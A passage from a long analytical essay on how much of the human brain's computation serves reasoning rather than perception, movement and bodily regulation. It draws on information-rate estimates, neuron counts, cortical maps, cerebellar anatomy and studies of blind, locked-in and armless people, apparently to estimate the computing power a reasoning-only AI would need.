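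Zheng and Meister quantified Moravec's contrast between the few bits in conscious thought and the billions of neural signals beneath it. Meister had studied the retina for years. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019) records an earlier interview in which Carlsmith asked him what the retina shows about the brain's computing power.

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. To measure how much information a person's behaviour carries, Zheng and Meister use the standard formula

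*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*).

Here *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the person will do in the next second. *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. If the person makes no mistakes, that observer can predict every action, and *H*(*A*|*C*) is zero. Two actions count as different only if the difference matters to the task.

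Their first example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or two words a second, and a word has about five characters. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore

2 words a second × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

It makes no difference how hard the typist hits each key, because that doesn't change the text.

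Slow fingers could be the cause, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates perceiving from moving. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study the cube first, then put on the blindfold and turn it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so it takes 65 bits to specify one of them. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the solver spent about 5.5 seconds looking, which gives

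65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 11.8 bits a second.

Other activities have rates within a factor of about five of this: about 5 bits a second for pressing the right key when a light comes on, 7 for expert Tetris, 18 for memorising a shuffled pack of cards, and 28 to 45 for reading. Separate laboratory measurements are at the low end. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, found that people can select and prioritise information at only 3 to 4 bits a second. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026), people pointed with a mouse at about 5 to 6 bits a second.

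The senses take in far more information than people act on. The human eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that handle daylight vision. Each can signal about 100 distinguishable levels and can change about 20 times a second, or roughly 270 bits a second. The cones of one eye can therefore carry about 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister round this to 10^9, divide it by the 10 bits a second that people act on, and get a ratio of 10^8.

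The ratio could easily be a hundred times smaller, because the cones carry 10^9 bits a second only under ideal conditions and usually carry less. The retina also compresses the signal before sending it on. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million, which other researchers scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. With that estimate, the ratio is still a million.

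Estimates of how much data a person learns from vary just as widely. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Xie and Alanwar cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who counted everything that reaches the eyes and calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about a million gigabytes, fifty times as much as the text in the largest training sets for language models.

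Zheng and Meister doubt that people learn much from the visual data they don't consciously notice. They cite an experiment in which the visual cortex of kittens raised among vertical stripes partly reorganised itself. The kittens had learned that the angles of edges fall within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about two bits of information. But this estimate counts only one overall fact about the kittens' surroundings and omits whatever an animal learns about particular objects and how they behave, which could be much more.

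### Why does the inner brain need so many neurons?

Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain works in two modes, which they call the outer brain and the inner brain. The outer brain handles sensory signals and muscle commands in millions of channels at once. The inner brain receives only the few bits that matter at the moment, combines them with goals and memories, and makes decisions, apparently one at a time.

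If brain tissue were divided in proportion to information flow, the inner brain would be tiny. Yet the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe and the region most closely linked to planning, has about a billion neurons. That is about as many as the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Zheng and Meister can explain why the visual cortex needs so many neurons. It has about 10,000 modules, each with about 100,000 neurons that analyse one small patch of the scene. But in *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, a December 2024 interview in The Transmitter, Meister said, "We have no useful theory for why the prefrontal cortex needs a billion neurons."

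The tasks psychologists usually assign to the inner brain seem to need very few neurons. A realistic simulation of simple decision-making uses 2,000 neurons, and AlexNet, an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has 650,000 units. By comparison, the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. Zheng and Meister also reject the idea that the brain needs many copies of each neuron because neurons are unreliable. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as a whole person.

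They speculate that the neurons may be needed for switching rapidly between tasks. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, and a driver looks from the road to the mirror to the speedometer within seconds. Each step needs different sensory information, and the circuits that redirect it could be very large. Most experiments would miss this because they have an animal make the same simple choice over and over. They also cannot explain why people follow only one line of thought at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel.

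If all of the prefrontal cortex's billion neurons are necessary, planning takes far more computation than you would expect from a rate of 10 bits a second. But a planning machine could be even smaller than believers in the argument about computing power expect if a few thousand artificial neurons could replace them. The 2,000-neuron simulation is poor evidence for that, because it only chooses between simple alternatives and nobody has shown that anything like it could design an experiment. If the prefrontal neurons redirect sensory information, a machine without senses might not need many of them, unless moving between the steps of a proof takes the same circuits.

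### Objections to the figure

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. He found the argument about conscious tasks convincing. Sauerbrei and his colleague Pruszynski later argued in a published comment, which Xie and Alanwar summarise, that the unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

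Their objection does not change the low rate for deliberate thought, and even supports the premise that most of the brain's computation serves perception, movement and the body.

The brain-implant company Paradromics estimates the missing information at about 465 bits a second, which is what it would take to describe the posture of 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. The calculation assumes that the joints move independently and that every position is equally likely, but neither is true of a walking person's knees and hips. It also counts changes of posture that don't matter to what the person is trying to do, which Zheng and Meister's definition is meant to exclude.

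Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, largely accepts the definition and explains why it gives such a low number. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. Each turn also requires the solver to position the fingers, steady the grip and correct the movement by touch, but the definition doesn't count these adjustments separately. The 10 bits a second therefore measure how often high-level choices change. Jiang also notes that all the measurements come from behaviour, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings in the brain that is never expressed in movement or speech. It is still unknown how large that stream might be.

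### A few bits can take a lot of computing

Even if no hidden stream exists, a low rate of information doesn't mean that the brain is doing little computation. In chess, a description of the board fits in about 240 bits, and choosing one of the 30 to 40 legal moves a player typically has takes about 5 bits. If Deep Blue spent three minutes on a move, its output was about 0.03 bits a second, hundreds of times less than a typist's, but it examined 36 billion positions in that time, the equivalent of nearly 600 trillion instructions.

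The rules and the position already determine which moves are best, so a player with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty to resolve. Real players have to compute what the position implies, and measures of information don't count that computation. Similarly, in mathematics, the answer to whether the conjecture that EQP proved is true is a single bit, however much computation it takes to find.

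Handling a lot of data can also take little computation. A cable can carry a billion bits of video a second without calculating anything, so the amount of data entering the eyes doesn't by itself show that seeing takes much computation. Moravec's calculation is useful because it includes the processing, which takes 100 instructions to get something useful out of each patch of the image.

The figure of 10 bits a second also doesn't separate thinking from perceiving and moving. Zheng and Meister's examples include copying text, tapping targets and recognising objects, which are all slow. AlexNet reduces an image of 1.2 million bits to a 10-bit answer. Zheng and Meister also estimated from published measurements that a tethered fly turning to follow a moving scene produces about 0.6 bits a second, a hundredth of what one neuron in its visual system transmits about the same kind of motion. Vision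 and flight take a lot of computation despite their low output, so a low output doesn't show that thinking takes little.

Perception and deliberate thought differ mainly in their input and their deadlines. Any part of a scene might matter, so a visual system has to do at least some work on all of it, many times a second. The minimum computation it needs therefore rises with the resolution and frame rate of the images. Reasoning about a problem that fits in a few hundred bits has no such minimum, and it can usually wait. The theorem prover EQP could take five weeks over its proof, whereas an animal has to see a predator in time to escape.

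There is no obvious limit to how much computation reasoning can take. If each chess position has 30 legal moves, a program that checks every possibility has to examine 30 times as many positions for each extra move it looks ahead. An AI that only reasons would not need the computation that people use to process sensory data, but it could still need a lot if its problems are hard and it has no better method than search.

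## How much of the human brain serves perception, movement and bodily regulation?

The argument about computing power assumes that most of the brain's neural computation serves perception, movement and bodily regulation. Comparing the retina with computer programs can't settle this, because it estimates the computation needed for one visual task, not how computation is divided across the whole brain. Nobody can directly measure how much computation a brain region does, so researchers usually count neurons or measure the surface area of the cortex instead. The answer depends heavily on which measure they use and where they draw the boundaries. The share left for reasoning could be as little as 1.4% of the brain's neurons or as much as half.

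### Counting neurons

To count the neurons in a piece of brain, a laboratory can break the tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that came from neurons, and count a few samples under a microscope. Each neuron has one nucleus, so the samples give an estimate for the whole piece. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, used this method to compare 41 species of mammal. Their figures for humans are:

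| Part of the brain | Neurons | Share of neurons | Approximate share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 19% | 82% |
| Cerebellum | 69 billion | 80% | 10% |
| Everything else | 0.69 billion | 0.8% | 8% |

The weights are rougher than the counts. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues give 1,233 grams for the cortex and the white matter (nerve fibres) beneath it. The other two shares assume a brain of 1,500 grams, about what Moravec used, and a cerebellum an eighth as large as the cortex.

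"Everything else" includes the brainstem, which controls breathing and heartbeat, and the hypothalamus, which controls hunger, body temperature and hormones. Even if every neuron in this group helped to run the body, bodily regulation would account for less than 1% of the brain's neurons. In the smoky shrew, the smallest-brained animal in the comparison, the same structures hold about 16% of the neurons. The human versions have 115 times as many neurons as the shrew's, evidently because a larger body takes more neurons to run, but the human cortex has 1,633 times as many and the human cerebellum 3,285 times as many.

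So bodily regulation gives the premise almost no support, at least by this count. The premise therefore depends on how much of the cortex and cerebellum serves perception and movement.

The small deep structures also do more than regulate the body. In *The prefrontal cortex* (2023), the neurologist Richard Levy describes loops that run from the prefrontal cortex through the basal ganglia and the thalamus, which lie deep in the brain, and back to the cortex. He writes that damage anywhere in one of these loops can disturb thinking and behaviour much as damage to the prefrontal cortex does, and sometimes more severely. A planning machine might therefore need some counterpart to these deep structures, although it would add few neurons to the total. Some of the cortex also helps to regulate the body. The lower and inner parts of the prefrontal cortex connect to the hypothalamus, and damage there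 can cause gluttony or poor bladder control.

The neuron counts are less certain than the familiar figure of 86 billion makes them seem. The figure of 16 billion for the cortex comes from only four brains. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review by Pittella (2024), lists four studies whose averages for the cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion. The lowest average comes from the largest study to use the nucleus-counting method, which included 43 brains. Individuals within a single study can differ by a factor of two or more.

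If the cerebellum has 69 billion neurons, the cortex has 13% of the brain's neurons using the lowest of these cortical averages and 23% using the highest. The cerebellum has at least three quarters. The estimate therefore depends much more on what the cerebellum does than on the exact number of cortical neurons.

### Half the cortex has a sensory or motor map

In much of the cortex, neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring parts of the world or the body. In visual areas, for example, nearby neurons respond to nearby points in the scene, and the motor cortex is organised by body part. Neuroscientists call such a layout a topological map.

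In *Topological Maps and Brain Computations From Low to High*, Sereno, Sood and Huang (2022) used a brain scanner to look for these maps. Volunteers watched a wedge-shaped pattern rotate around a central point, listened to sounds that swept up and down in pitch, and moved one body part after another from face to foot. If activity travelled across a patch of cortex in step with the stimulus or movement, the patch contained a map. They found 117 mapped areas in each hemisphere: 57 visual, 34 auditory, 20 for touch and body position, and 6 motor. Together these areas cover 47% of the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex.

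David Van Essen, a neuroanatomist at Washington University in St. Louis, had reached a similar total by a different method twenty years earlier. He mapped the results of published brain-imaging studies onto a scan of one person's right hemisphere. In *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex*, he estimated that 27% of the cortex is mainly visual, 8% mainly auditory, 7% concerned with touch and body position, and 7% motor. These add up to 49%, and the other 51% includes large regions for cognition, emotion and language.

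These totals agree well, but they don't cleanly separate the cortex used for sensing and moving from the cortex used for thinking. Sereno and colleagues found several maps in the frontal lobe, including some in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lobe's upper outer side, and one in area 45, part of the language region called Broca's area. Levy includes both regions in the part of the prefrontal cortex that people need for planning and abstraction. Sereno and colleagues also reject the common assumption that a region with a simple map can't support higher thought. If they are right, some of the 47% also serves reasoning.

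The 47% could also underestimate sensory cortex. In owl monkeys, whose visual areas researchers have charted with electrodes, the front of the inferotemporal cortex is visual but has no apparent map. A scanner can also miss very small maps. Some owl monkey maps of a quarter of the visual field are narrower than a single measuring point in a typical brain scan. Human maps may never be that small, but nobody has established how small they can be.

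### How much of the cortex is visual?

Published figures for vision's share of the human cortex run from about 20% to roughly a third, mainly because researchers define visual cortex differently. The lowest figure comes from Brian Wandell's group at Stanford. *Visual Areas in Humans* (Wandell, Dumoulin and Brewer, 2008) defines visual cortex as the regions that respond powerfully when light stimulates the retina. These regions are the whole occipital lobe, at the back of the head, and parts of the adjacent temporal and parietal lobes.

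Van Essen's 27% includes any cortex whose function is mainly visual, even if it does other things too. It also includes a large part of the parietal lobe that becomes active when people shift attention or move their eyes to a target. *Visual system architecture* (Winawer and Horiguchi, 2015) also relies on Van Essen for its estimate of about 25%.

Van Essen's estimate of a third is older. Around 1909 the German anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex into numbered areas according to how the cells in its layers looked under a microscope. Van Essen (2001) counted seven of these areas as visual in addition to the primary visual cortex, based on brain scans and brain injuries. Counting whole areas gives a larger total, since an area can count as visual even if vision uses only part of it. The estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to. About a fifth of the cortex responds strongly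 to light, about a quarter is mainly visual, and a third lies in areas that are at least partly visual.

Vision takes up a much larger share of the cortex in monkeys than in humans. In the macaque, which vision researchers have studied intensively, Van Essen classed 52% of the cortex as visual, 10% as concerned with touch, 8% as motor, 3% as auditory and 1% as concerned with smell. That left 25% for everything else. People who apply macaque figures to humans will therefore greatly overestimate how much of the human brain is for seeing.

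The human share is lower because the rest of the cortex grew more, not because visual cortex shrank. Van Essen reports that the human cortex has about ten times the surface area of the macaque's, but that the primary visual cortex is only about twice as large. If the macaque's whole cortex has an area of 1, and the human cortex an area of 10, then

visual cortex grew from 0.52 to 2.7, about 5 times, and

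cortex that is neither sensory nor motor grew from 0.25 to 5.1, about 20 times.

*Association Cortex Size*, a reference page from the human-origins research centre CARTA, reports that the basic sensory and motor areas are about the same absolute size in humans and apes. Humans have much larger brains mostly because they have much more association cortex, the cortex outside the primary sensory and motor areas. The underlying measurements are old, mainly from 1912 and 1968, but they show the same pattern as Van Essen's.

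The growth of association cortex in humans doesn't fit well with Moravec's description of reasoning as a thin veneer. Apes have about as much basic sensory and motor cortex as people but can't do science. If association cortex explains the difference, the ability to do science came with a great deal of extra tissue. Some of that tissue may serve other purposes, because people also differ from apes in language, social life and skill with tools, and any of these could have required more cortex.

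Human visual cortex is at least five times as large as the macaque's, even though each human eye has only about 1 million optic nerve fibres and each macaque eye about 1.5 million, so the size of visual cortex doesn't depend only on how much the eyes send it. Wandell and colleagues suggest that human visual cortex does more processing and organises information for other parts of the cortex, such as those for language and reading. If so, part of visual cortex exists because people think and read, and a machine that reasons about text or diagrams might need something like it.

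Hutmacher (2019), in *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision*, questions whether it makes sense to assign brain regions to single senses. Even the primary sensory areas take in information from other senses, and the visual cortex of blind people takes part in reading Braille. These findings don't change how much cortex is active when a sighted person looks at something, but they do mean that "visual" describes what a region usually does, and not necessarily the only computation it could perform.

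### Where does the prefrontal cortex begin?

The prefrontal cortex is the obvious candidate for the region responsible for planning and scientific thought, so its size is the simplest estimate of how much of the brain reasoning needs. Published figures for its share of the human cortex range from about 8% to 30%.

Brodmann's figure was 29% for humans, compared with 17% for chimpanzees and 11.5% for rhesus monkeys. For most of a century, people used numbers like these to argue that human intelligence comes from an unusually large front of the brain.

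The lower figure comes from *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues, 2013), which examined the right half of the cortex of a 65-year-old woman who had died of causes unrelated to the brain. The researchers cut it from front to back into 101 slices, each 2 millimetres thick, and counted the neurons in each. The prefrontal slices held 7.6% of the cortex's neurons and 10% of its grey matter, the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies.

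Most of the gap between 29% and 10% comes from the choice of boundary for the prefrontal cortex. Ribeiro and colleagues classed as prefrontal all the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. That boundary is easy to find on any primate's brain, which makes it useful for comparing species. But it is a flat cut through a curved structure, and it leaves out areas farther back that most anatomists would include.

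There is no agreed boundary to use instead. Levy reviews three anatomical ways of defining the prefrontal cortex, and finds a problem with each:

- **Its position** at the front of the brain works on the outer surface, where the motor areas mark its rear edge. On the underside and the inner surface, its rear edge is unclear.
- **Its cell layers** set most of it apart, since it has a well-developed fourth layer of small, densely packed cells. But some regions that neurologists regard as prefrontal lack that layer.
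- **Its input** from a particular part of the thalamus takes in those regions, but the same part of the thalamus also sends signals to the parietal and temporal lobes.

Levy thinks that the best anatomical definition of the prefrontal cortex combines cell layers and connections, and that a functional definition would probably be better still. But a functional definition would make the argument about computing power circular. If the prefrontal cortex is defined as the region that plans and reasons, then using its size to estimate how much of the brain serves planning and reasoning assumes that no other region is needed.

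Levy's own account suggests that reasoning also depends on regions outside the prefrontal cortex. The outer, upper part of the prefrontal cortex, which matters most for reasoning, connects mainly with association areas in the temporal and parietal lobes, which combine information from several senses. Reasoning may not need all of the prefrontal cortex, however. The lower and inner parts deal largely with emotion, reward and bodily functions, some of which a machine for doing science might be able to omit.

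Estimates also disagree partly because some count neurons and others measure cortical area. Neurons are much denser at the back of the cortex than at the front. Ribeiro and colleagues found about 18,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter in the prefrontal slices and about 58,000 in the primary visual cortex. Each square millimetre of surface had around 20,000 neurons beneath it at the very front of the brain and more than 90,000 in parts of the primary visual cortex. Counting neurons therefore makes vision's share look larger and reasoning's share look smaller than measuring area does.

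The rearmost 29 slices contained 23% of the grey matter but 33% of the neurons, or about 5 billion if the whole cortex has 16 billion. Wandell, Dumoulin and Brewer (2007), in *Visual Field Maps in Human Cortex*, also estimated that the visual cortex has about 5 billion neurons, but they took 20% of a total of 25 billion and assumed that neurons are evenly spread. The match is partly coincidence, because their total was higher and their density for visual cortex was too low. The rear slices also don't correspond exactly to visual cortex. Ribeiro and colleagues grouped them together because they were unusually dense, and called them "occipital" without tracing the anatomical border of the occipital lobe.

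The percentages come from only one hemisphere, and some tissue was lost during cutting, so the exact figures could differ in other people. But a threefold difference in density is large enough that the general pattern probably holds.

### The cerebellum's 69 billion neurons

Premise 1 is easy to defend by counting neurons and assigning the whole cerebellum to movement, but both steps have problems. The cerebellum contains four fifths of the brain's neurons, so this method assigns that share to movement before counting any neurons in the cortex.

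Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are tiny and receive only a few inputs each. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues explain how to compare the sizes of neurons without measuring them one by one. If a bowl of a given volume contains fewer peach stones, the peaches must be bigger, and if a gram of brain contains fewer neurons, each neuron with all its branches must take up more room. Dividing the weight of each structure by its number of neurons gives

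1,233 grams ÷ 16 billion ≈ 77 billionths of a gram per neuron in the cortex, and

154 grams ÷ 69 billion ≈ 2.2 billionths of a gram per neuron in the cerebellum.

The weights include supporting cells and wiring as well as the neurons themselves. On average, the cortex has about 35 times as much tissue per neuron as the cerebellum, and much of that tissue consists of the branches through which neurons communicate. Counting neurons in the two regions as equal therefore almost certainly exaggerates the cerebellum's share of the brain's computation.

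The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons and 10% of its weight, and its share of surface area falls in between. Like the cortex, it is a thin sheet, but much more tightly folded. Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues (2020), in *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area*, scanned a preserved human cerebellum for 12 hours at very high resolution and unfolded it by computer. Flattened out, it would form a strip nearly a metre long and about 10 centimetres wide. Its surface area is 1,590 square centimetres, or 78% of the neocortex's, in about an eighth of the volume. That is 44% of the combined area of the two sheets.

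Much of the human cerebellum also seems to do something other than coordinate movement. During human evolution, it grew most in the regions that connect to association areas in the frontal and parietal lobes. Sereno, Diedrichsen and their colleagues found that the cerebellum had 78% of the surface area of the neocortex in their human specimen, but only a third in a macaque measured the same way. They think the increase probably accommodates more connections from the parietal and prefrontal cortex, and that a large cerebellum may have mattered as much as a large neocortex for language, toolmaking and complex social life.

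They also suggest that such regions might help people rearrange the steps of a plan, or perhaps even the terms of an equation. The regions could do this through the same arrangement found in the parts of the cerebellum that receive touch signals, where small patches representing distant parts of the body lie side by side. That arrangement may help an animal coordinate, say, a hand and the mouth.

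That last idea is speculation, and connections alone don't show that the cerebellum is necessary for thought. It might only make reasoning faster or smoother, and the rare people born without a cerebellum are better evidence of whether it is necessary than anatomy is. But the connections do matter for dividing up the brain, because if much of the cerebellum works with association cortex, it is wrong to count all its 69 billion neurons as serving movement.

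### The share left for reasoning

The table below gives four possible answers, from the narrowest definition to the broadest.

| What counts as serving reasoning | Neurons | Share of all neurons | Share of brain weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex in front of the corpus callosum | 1.2 billion | 1.4% | 8% |
| Prefrontal cortex by Brodmann's figure | 3.5 billion | 4% | 24% |
| All cortex without a sensory or motor map | 7.3 billion | 9% | 44% |
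| The same, plus half the cerebellum | 42 billion | 49% | 49% |

The top row uses figures for the prefrontal cortex. If 7.6% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons are prefrontal, that is 1.2 billion neurons, or 1.4% of the brain's 86 billion. The prefrontal cortex has 10% of the cortex's grey matter, and the cortex makes up 82% of the brain's weight, so the prefrontal share by weight is about 8%. This assumes that each region's white matter is proportional to its grey matter.

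The next two rows allow for differences in neuron density. In Ribeiro and colleagues' prefrontal slices, neurons were about 76% as dense as in the cortex as a whole. If that holds throughout Brodmann's larger region, 29% of the cortex contains about 22% of its neurons. For the cortex without maps, which has 53% of the area, the calculation uses the average density in all but the rearmost slices, about 87% of the overall average. The bottom row's figure of half the cerebellum is illustrative, because there is no agreed percentage for how much of the cerebellum connects to association cortex.

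The 98.6% of the brain's neurons outside the prefrontal cortex don't all serve perception, movement and the body. They include many of the neurons for language and long-term memory, which a machine that does science would also need. The 1.4% in the prefrontal cortex therefore supports the case for a very small reasoning machine, and the rows for the prefrontal cortex are realistic, only if such a machine could handle language and store knowledge much more compactly than the human brain does.

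The two bottom rows of the table test Premise 1, which is only about how much of the brain serves perception, movement and regulation. If the whole cerebellum serves movement, about 91% of the brain's neurons serve these functions, and the premise is clearly true. If half the cerebellum works with association cortex, the figure falls to 51%. The corresponding figures by weight are 56% and 51%. "Most of the brain" is therefore defensible on every line of the table, but in three of these four calculations it means only slightly more than half, by a margin smaller than the uncertainty about the maps.

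If perception, movement and bodily regulation use only slightly more than half of the brain, excluding them only roughly halves the computing power needed, because the formula *B* × *f* / *e* is proportional to *f*, the fraction of the brain's computation that planning and science need. A tenfold reduction based on anatomy would require showing that reasoning needs little more than the prefrontal cortex, or that neuron count is the right measure of computation and the cerebellum is irrelevant to reasoning.

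### Neurons, synapses or area?

Measuring by neurons or by weight makes the biggest difference for cortex without sensory or motor maps, which has 9% of the brain's neurons but 44% of its weight. Neuroscientists haven't settled how brains compute, so it's unclear which figure is closer to this cortex's share of the computation.

Neurons are the easiest unit to count, and each sends its own signal. But counting them gives a granule cell with a few inputs the same weight as a cortical neuron with thousands. Surface area has a similar weakness, since a square millimetre of cortex can cover 20,000 neurons or more than 90,000.

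Synapses are probably a better guide. In an artificial neural network, most of the arithmetic consists of multiplying each incoming signal by the strength of its connection. If brains work in a roughly similar way, the computation in a region should depend on how many synapses it has and how often signals reach them. Pittella notes that neurons in association areas, which serve reasoning, have more synapses and more elaborate branches than those elsewhere in the cortex, so these areas' share of the synapses should be larger than their share of the neurons.

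Weight is a crude substitute for a count of synapses. Neurons with larger branches have room for more synapses, but white matter is mostly long-distance nerve fibers, which add a lot of weight and few synapses. The table's shares by weight are therefore probably closer to the truth than its shares by neuron count, but they are still not accurate.

Even a complete count of synapses wouldn't show how much computing each part of the brain does. Some synapses carry signals many times a second and others hardly any, and a neuron's branches may do some computing of their own before it sends a signal. Active tissue uses more energy, but researchers disagree about whether the brain's energy use even scales with its number of neurons. Moravec's objection to Sandberg, that results matter and not the amount of switching, also applies here, because two regions with the same number of synapses could differ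 greatly in useful computation. The primary visual cortex has several times as many neurons under each square millimetre of surface as the front of the brain, but many of them repeat the same analysis for different patches of the scene. An efficient program might reproduce that repetitive work with much less computation than one would expect from the anatomy, or the less regular work of the prefrontal cortex might be easier to compress.

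## Does reasoning survive when sight, movement or part of the brain is missing?

Anatomy shows roughly how much of the brain handles seeing and moving, but not whether reasoning would still work without those parts. Studying people who lack sight, movement or part of the brain comes closer to testing this. Their cases are evidence about premise 2, that planning and science don't need the rest of the brain, and premise 3, that what remains can work alone.

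Losing a sense or the use of the limbs is different from losing brain tissue. Someone whose eyes have never worked still has the part of the cortex that would have handled sight, and it may be doing something useful. The argument about computing power is about leaving that part out, so a blind person who reasons well is much weaker evidence for it than it might seem.

### Blind people still have a visual cortex

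Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one. In 1711 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, a chair Isaac Newton had held. His career shows that someone with almost no visual experience can learn and do advanced mathematics. He presumably still had a visual cortex, so his case doesn't show that someone could do this without one.

The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues found that parts of visual cortex become active when people blind from birth listen to sentences or do arithmetic. So there are at least three possible explanations for why blind people reason well. Visual cortex may contribute nothing to anyone's reasoning. It may contribute something, such as keeping track of where things are, that it can learn from touch and hearing as well as from sight. Or it may have taken on extra work in language and number in blind people, so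 that they reason with more cortex than sighted people do. Good reasoning in blind people is consistent with all three, so it can't show whether a machine could reason without a counterpart to visual cortex.

A person blinded by eye disease manages without the work of the eyes but may still use the rest of the brain. By Moravec's figures, two retinas account for only 0.002% of a whole brain's computation.

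It would be much stronger evidence if a patient could still reason as before after a stroke destroyed the visual cortex itself. But that patient would have grown up with a visual cortex, so the case would show that a person can keep reasoning without one, but not that a person can learn to reason without one.

### Thinking without being able to move

People with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware but almost completely paralysed. The usual cause is a stroke in the front of the pons, part of the brainstem, which cuts the nerve fibres that carry commands from the cortex to the muscles. Most patients can still blink and move their eyes up and down.

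Some people with locked-in syndrome do demanding intellectual work. *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, 2009) describes a lawyer who gives legal opinions by blinking in Morse code. The magazine editor Jean-Dominique Bauby composed a book in his head and dictated it letter by letter, blinking his left eyelid when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter. The physicist Stephen Hawking, who had motor neuron disease rather than a stroke, wrote by selecting words on a screen with one finger.

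Formal tests are less conclusive. Gosseries and colleagues compared six patients with 40 healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone answered with eye movements, so that paralysis wouldn't put the patients at a disadvantage. On tests of attention, short-term memory, language and executive functioning (the planning and control of one's own behaviour), the patients' scores did not differ significantly from the healthy group's. But with only six patients, a standard statistical test would miss a deficit of 0.8 standard deviations, or 12 points on an IQ scale, more than half the time.

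Other results are mixed. Doctors tested eleven patients, ten of them between one and six years after their injury, using questions they could answer with their eyes. None had lost verbal intelligence, but five did badly on at least one test. Three of those five also had damage to the cortex or the thalamus, and the other two showed only weakness or fatigue on one or two tasks. The eleventh patient, whose damage was confined to the brainstem, was thinking well again within six months.

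*Evidence of persisting cognitive impairment in a case series of patients* (2009) compared nine locked-in patients with 16 healthy people and with seven patients who had damage to the frontal lobes or to the frontal and temporal lobes. The locked-in patients had significant trouble with mental calculation, problem solving, complex sentences, and some kinds of memory and hearing. Four of the nine did badly on at least three of the 19 tests. The patients with frontal damage did even worse than the locked-in patients.

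Something other than paralysis may have caused these difficulties. The front of the pons also contains the main relay from the cortex to the cerebellum, so a stroke there can partly disconnect the two. Fatigue or hidden damage elsewhere could also lower the scores. But calculation and problem solving are close to the abilities the argument is about, so it would be wrong to say that all locked-in patients reason normally.

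Even if they all did, the saving in computation would be very small. Gosseries and colleagues cite early brain scans in which no area of the patients' cortex used significantly less energy than in healthy people. The motor cortex has lost its connection to the muscles but is still active. Locked-in patients therefore show that people can reason without carrying out movements, but not that they can reason without the parts of the brain that plan movements. They had also learned to reason before they were paralysed.

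Coma is a reason for caution about premise 3. Damage to other parts of the brainstem can leave a patient unconscious even though the cortex is intact. The brainstem has far less than 1% of the brain's neurons, but people can't think without the brainstem regions that keep them awake. Although a machine might need only a power supply instead, this example shows that a region's size is a poor guide to whether the rest of the brain can work without it.

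### Recognising movements that one can't make

People born without arms offer a test of motor simulation because they have never made the arm and hand movements they see others make. According to this theory, people understand an action by mentally imitating it with their own motor system. The theory concerns perception more than reasoning, but if it were right, understanding a guitarist's hand movements would depend on the brain systems that move one's own hands.

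Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, ran eight experiments with people born with no arms or very short ones. Although individuals varied somewhat, these people perceived, predicted, understood and remembered arm movements as efficiently as others. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that people recognise actions by sight, without needing to imitate them.

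Vannuscorps and Caramazza later revised part of that conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), which added three people to five from the original study and compared all eight with 27 people who had typical limbs. In one experiment, participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as cutting with scissors, in clips that lengthened in steps until they could name each action. People born without full arms needed a median of 4.3 steps and the others needed 4.7, or a little under a second of video for both groups.

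A harder experiment reduced the actor to 12 moving dots placed at the main joints. Seven of the eight people had working legs, and the results below are for them. The figures are median scores out of 20:

| | Arm actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Born without full arms | 10 | 18 |
| Typical limbs | 14 | 17 |

The eighth person, who had no arms or legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Nearly everyone recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor mimed them in ordinary video, so the difficulty came from the dots rather than the actions.

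Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that silently imitating a confusing movement helps people hold it in memory while they work out what it is, much as repeating a phone number helps them remember it. If so, people can identify easy movements without the motor system, but it helps with hard ones. The same could be true of reasoning, in which case ordinary tests would underestimate how much of the brain a scientist uses. For example, a locked-in patient might pass every clinical test and still have lost an ability that matters in research.

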